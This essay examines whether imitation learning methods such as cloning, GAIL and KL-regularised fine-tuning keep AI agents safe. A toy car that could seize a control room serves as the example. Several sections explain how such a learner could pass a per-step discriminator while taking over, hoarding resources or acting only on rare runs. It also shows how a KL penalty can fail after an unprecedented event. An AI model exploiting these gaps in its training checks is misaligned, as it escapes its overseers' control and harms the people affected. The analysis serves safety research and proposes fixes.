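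They answer that seizing resources makes most sense for long-term goals, whereas a prediction is due almost at once. But they put more weight on what this part of the program could learn from its experience. Its choices have only ever changed a calculation that ended when the prediction came out. A model of the world in which its choices have no other effects fits all of that experience. A model in which its choices could also affect the outside world, perhaps by making the hardware malfunction in some useful way, needs an extra assumption that the experience doesn't support. If this part of the program prefers simpler models, it has no reason to try to affect the outside world.

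To predict people, the program may need to know a lot about the Earth, including its computers. Cohen and Hutter argue that this isn't enough for planning. The program would also need to know what would happen if it chose differently, and a description of the Earth as it is doesn't include that.

### Is perfect planning simpler to learn than human planning?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) raises a different worry, that an imitator could learn to plan without a person's limits and so have instrumental goals that the person lacks. People plan, so a good imitator of their decisions should learn something close to their planning, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a person might look only a few weeks ahead, or stop wanting more of something once she has enough, and the imitator might not. Krueger also notes that such mistakes may be fairly harmless, and is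 very uncertain how much the problem matters.

Cohen and Hutter restate this as a claim about simplicity. "Do X optimally" may be a simpler rule than "do X as a human would", and the optimal way to do X might begin with taking over the world. They reply that the recordings rule this out, because even people who care enough about a paper to spend hours on its wording don't first take over the world to make sure it turns out well. A learner could fit the recordings by applying the optimal rule only in the few situations where people happened to act optimally, but that would make its model of the whole dataset more complicated.

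The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* considers a learner that plans as people do but gets their goals slightly wrong. It argues that this learner's behaviour would look nothing like an attempt to take over the world.

These replies work well against a planner whose methods would have looked strange in the recorded situations, but less well if the demonstrator never had the opportunity to use such methods. Suppose a control room beside the road operates every gate in town, and its door was locked during all the demonstrations. The recordings would be the same whether or not the driver would go in if the door were open, so a learner could copy her recorded driving perfectly and still be wrong about what she would do then.

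The order in which a network learns could also matter, because it might learn that planning explains much of what people do before it learns how limited their planning is. This stage may be harmless in a half-trained cloning network, which only predicts recorded actions. But in adversarial imitation the half-trained policy is already acting, which is a reason to keep early training in a simulator.

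### What changes when later steps count

The reply to Yudkowsky depends heavily on supervised learning. But when GAIL trains the toy car, each action changes where the car goes, and the car's reward depends on how the discriminator scores the result. The car's experience therefore contains plenty of evidence that its actions affect the world.

Part of the reply still holds if the car practises in a simulator. Its actions move a simulated car and open simulated gates, but nothing suggests that they could alter the discriminator or the computer running it. So we have less reason to expect the car to tamper with its training than to open a gate.

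The point about short-term goals no longer holds in general, but how much this matters depends on the length of a step. If the car makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, a reward seven seconds away has half its full weight, and a reward a minute away has 0.24%. The car technically has a long-horizon objective, but it would gain almost nothing from a plan that takes hours. For a reward a day away to keep half its weight, γ would have to be about 0.9999992. With one decision a day, though, γ = 0.99 would give a reward 69 days away half its weight.

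Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous than imitators. Engineers train these agents to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible. Adversarial imitation belongs partly to both groups, because it uses reinforcement learning over many steps to make an agent resemble its demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about supervised learners therefore doesn't settle whether adversarial imitation is safe.

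### What a discriminator can miss

The argument from indistinguishability partly carries over to adversarial imitation. If the discriminator can detect that the car has entered the control room, the car's reward falls. Enough training should therefore discourage any behaviour that is visible to the discriminator and that the demonstrator never showed.

But GAIL's discriminator scores each step separately. Suppose the car spends 60 steps taking control of the gates and then drives exactly like the demonstrator for 9,940 steps. If the discriminator receives only the car's position and action, it can identify the first 60 steps as the learner's, but it can't tell the rest from the demonstrator's. A person who had watched the whole run would still know that the car controlled the gates.

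A long-horizon learner may accept a temporary loss of reward for entering the control room if it would otherwise lose more reward to closed gates, much as it would leave the road to fetch the guard rail. Adding a record of past events to the discriminator's input could remove this incentive. The input at every later step would include the car's visit to the control room, so driving normally afterwards would no longer restore the full reward.

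Training the discriminator to ignore irrelevant surroundings can make this problem worse, because a discriminator that ignores the gates doesn't penalise the car for taking control of all of them.

A learner can also accumulate resources while matching the demonstrator's average behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator buys one can of fuel on every trip, while the learner buys 100 cans on one trip in a hundred and none on the others. Both average one can per trip. A discriminator that receives the purchase of each can separately, but not the number of cans in the boot, may not be able to distinguish the two.

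The commonly used reward −ln(1 − D) is also close to zero for any step that is clearly not the demonstrator's, so the car loses almost no further reward by making such a step far more extreme.

### Rare takeovers and close matches

A learner could copy the demonstrator perfectly on 999 runs out of 1,000 and seize control on the remaining one. If the demonstrator never does this, the usual measures of mismatch between whole runs are as follows.

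| Measure | Value for this learner | Largest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation distance | 0.001 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in GAIL | 0.0007 | 1.39 |
| KL(demonstrator‖learner), as in cloning with log loss | 0.001 | Infinite |
| KL(learner‖demonstrator), as in MiniLLM | Infinite | Infinite |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outcomes. By this measure and the next two, this learner is an excellent imitator. Only the last measure rules out the takeover, because the demonstrator's probability of taking over is exactly zero. A language model used as the demonstrator gives every text a nonzero probability. If it gave the takeover a probability of one in a billion, the divergence would be only about 0.013.

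Training can still reduce a small mismatch, but only if the behaviour appears during training. A takeover that happens on one run in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 practice runs. Over a million runs after training, it would happen about 100 times.

### Would people take control if they could?

The locked control room also illustrates an objection to Cohen and Hutter's main argument. When Grilo (2024) posted *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett accepted its conclusion but found the reasoning weak. He pointed out that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so the fact that it hasn't happened is little evidence of what people would do if they could, or of what a more capable imitator of them would do.

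Grilo replied that most people stop seeking more power at some point. Someone given $10 million would probably invest it safely rather than gamble on reaching $10 trillion. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could get and spend it. He expects imitators to be safe mainly because imitation is unlikely to give them extreme powers, but he doesn't consider weakness a sound basis for safety in the long run.

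Geoffrey Miller added that some people would welcome mass death, so a system that imitated them could be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. Grilo answered that such groups are unlikely to train the most capable systems, which are very expensive, and that many who call for a smaller population wouldn't kill anyone to bring it about.

Barnett's objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. People would be reluctant to let everyone die, including their own families, even if they had power. So Cohen and Hutter give a better reason to think that an imitator of ordinary people wouldn't exterminate them than to think that it wouldn't take control.

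### Copying the means without the end

Demonstrators do gather resources on a smaller scale. If a driver refuels whenever her tank is half empty, a learner can copy the habit without wanting to get anywhere. If both became more capable, the driver would get better at achieving her own aims, but the learner should only get better at copying the driver as she was during the demonstrations.

An imitator might have to reason from the driver's aims to predict what she would do in new situations, which could make it as goal-directed as she is. If a charging station opened after training, for example, an imitator that understood why she refuels might use it, while one that had only learned the habit might drive past. Even the imitator that used it would have no reason, as an imitator, to take more electricity than she would. Today's methods don't guarantee either outcome, since the network's behaviour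 at the station depends on how it generalises.

The training reward also matters. As with the car that stood at the petrol pump, occupancy matching discourages the agent from refuelling too often, while a nearly fixed reward for demonstrated actions does little to discourage it.

Even perfect imitation limits only what each copy does individually. If engineers put 1,000 copies on the road, each could refuel exactly as often as the demonstrator, yet together they could use up all the fuel at the town's only pump.

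### After the door opens

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a penalty for diverging from an imitator, KL(agent‖imitator), restrains an agent that also has a separate reward. Developers often train language models this way. The paper proves that if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor, the penalty can fail after an unprecedented event.

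Such a predictor assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. One hypothesis is that she behaves as usual until the control-room door opens, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Until the door opens, it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that she always behaves as usual, so earlier data can't favor one over the other.

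Suppose, for illustration, that the extra part takes 20 bits to describe. The hypothesis then keeps at least about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. An agent that switches to maximising reward when the door opens diverges from the imitator by at most 20 bits in total, or 0.002 bits per action over 10,000 actions. More recordings help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly.

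Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning while keeping it close to Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. Mixtral rarely gives simple behaviours a very low probability, and the fine-tuned model exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. The theorem doesn't apply directly to adversarial imitation, where the agent is rewarded for resembling the demonstrator. But a discriminator trained only on a demonstrator who lacked power has no examples of what the demonstrator would do with it.

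The imitator could instead ask the demonstrator what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and otherwise lets the demonstrator choose. Suppose one model gives "go in" a probability of 0.9 and "drive on" 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The learner goes in with probability 0.2, drives on with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7.

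The paper proves an upper limit on the probability, under this learner, of any event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. The learner also asks the demonstrator for help less and less often. In a toy simulation of a travel agency whose clients quit if they get the wrong kind of restaurant, it asked an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

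The proof requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the models the learner considers. The most general version takes too much computation to run, so a practical system would need approximations. Even a perfect version would only make the learner about as safe as the demonstrator it asks, so if she would go into the control room, the learner could too.
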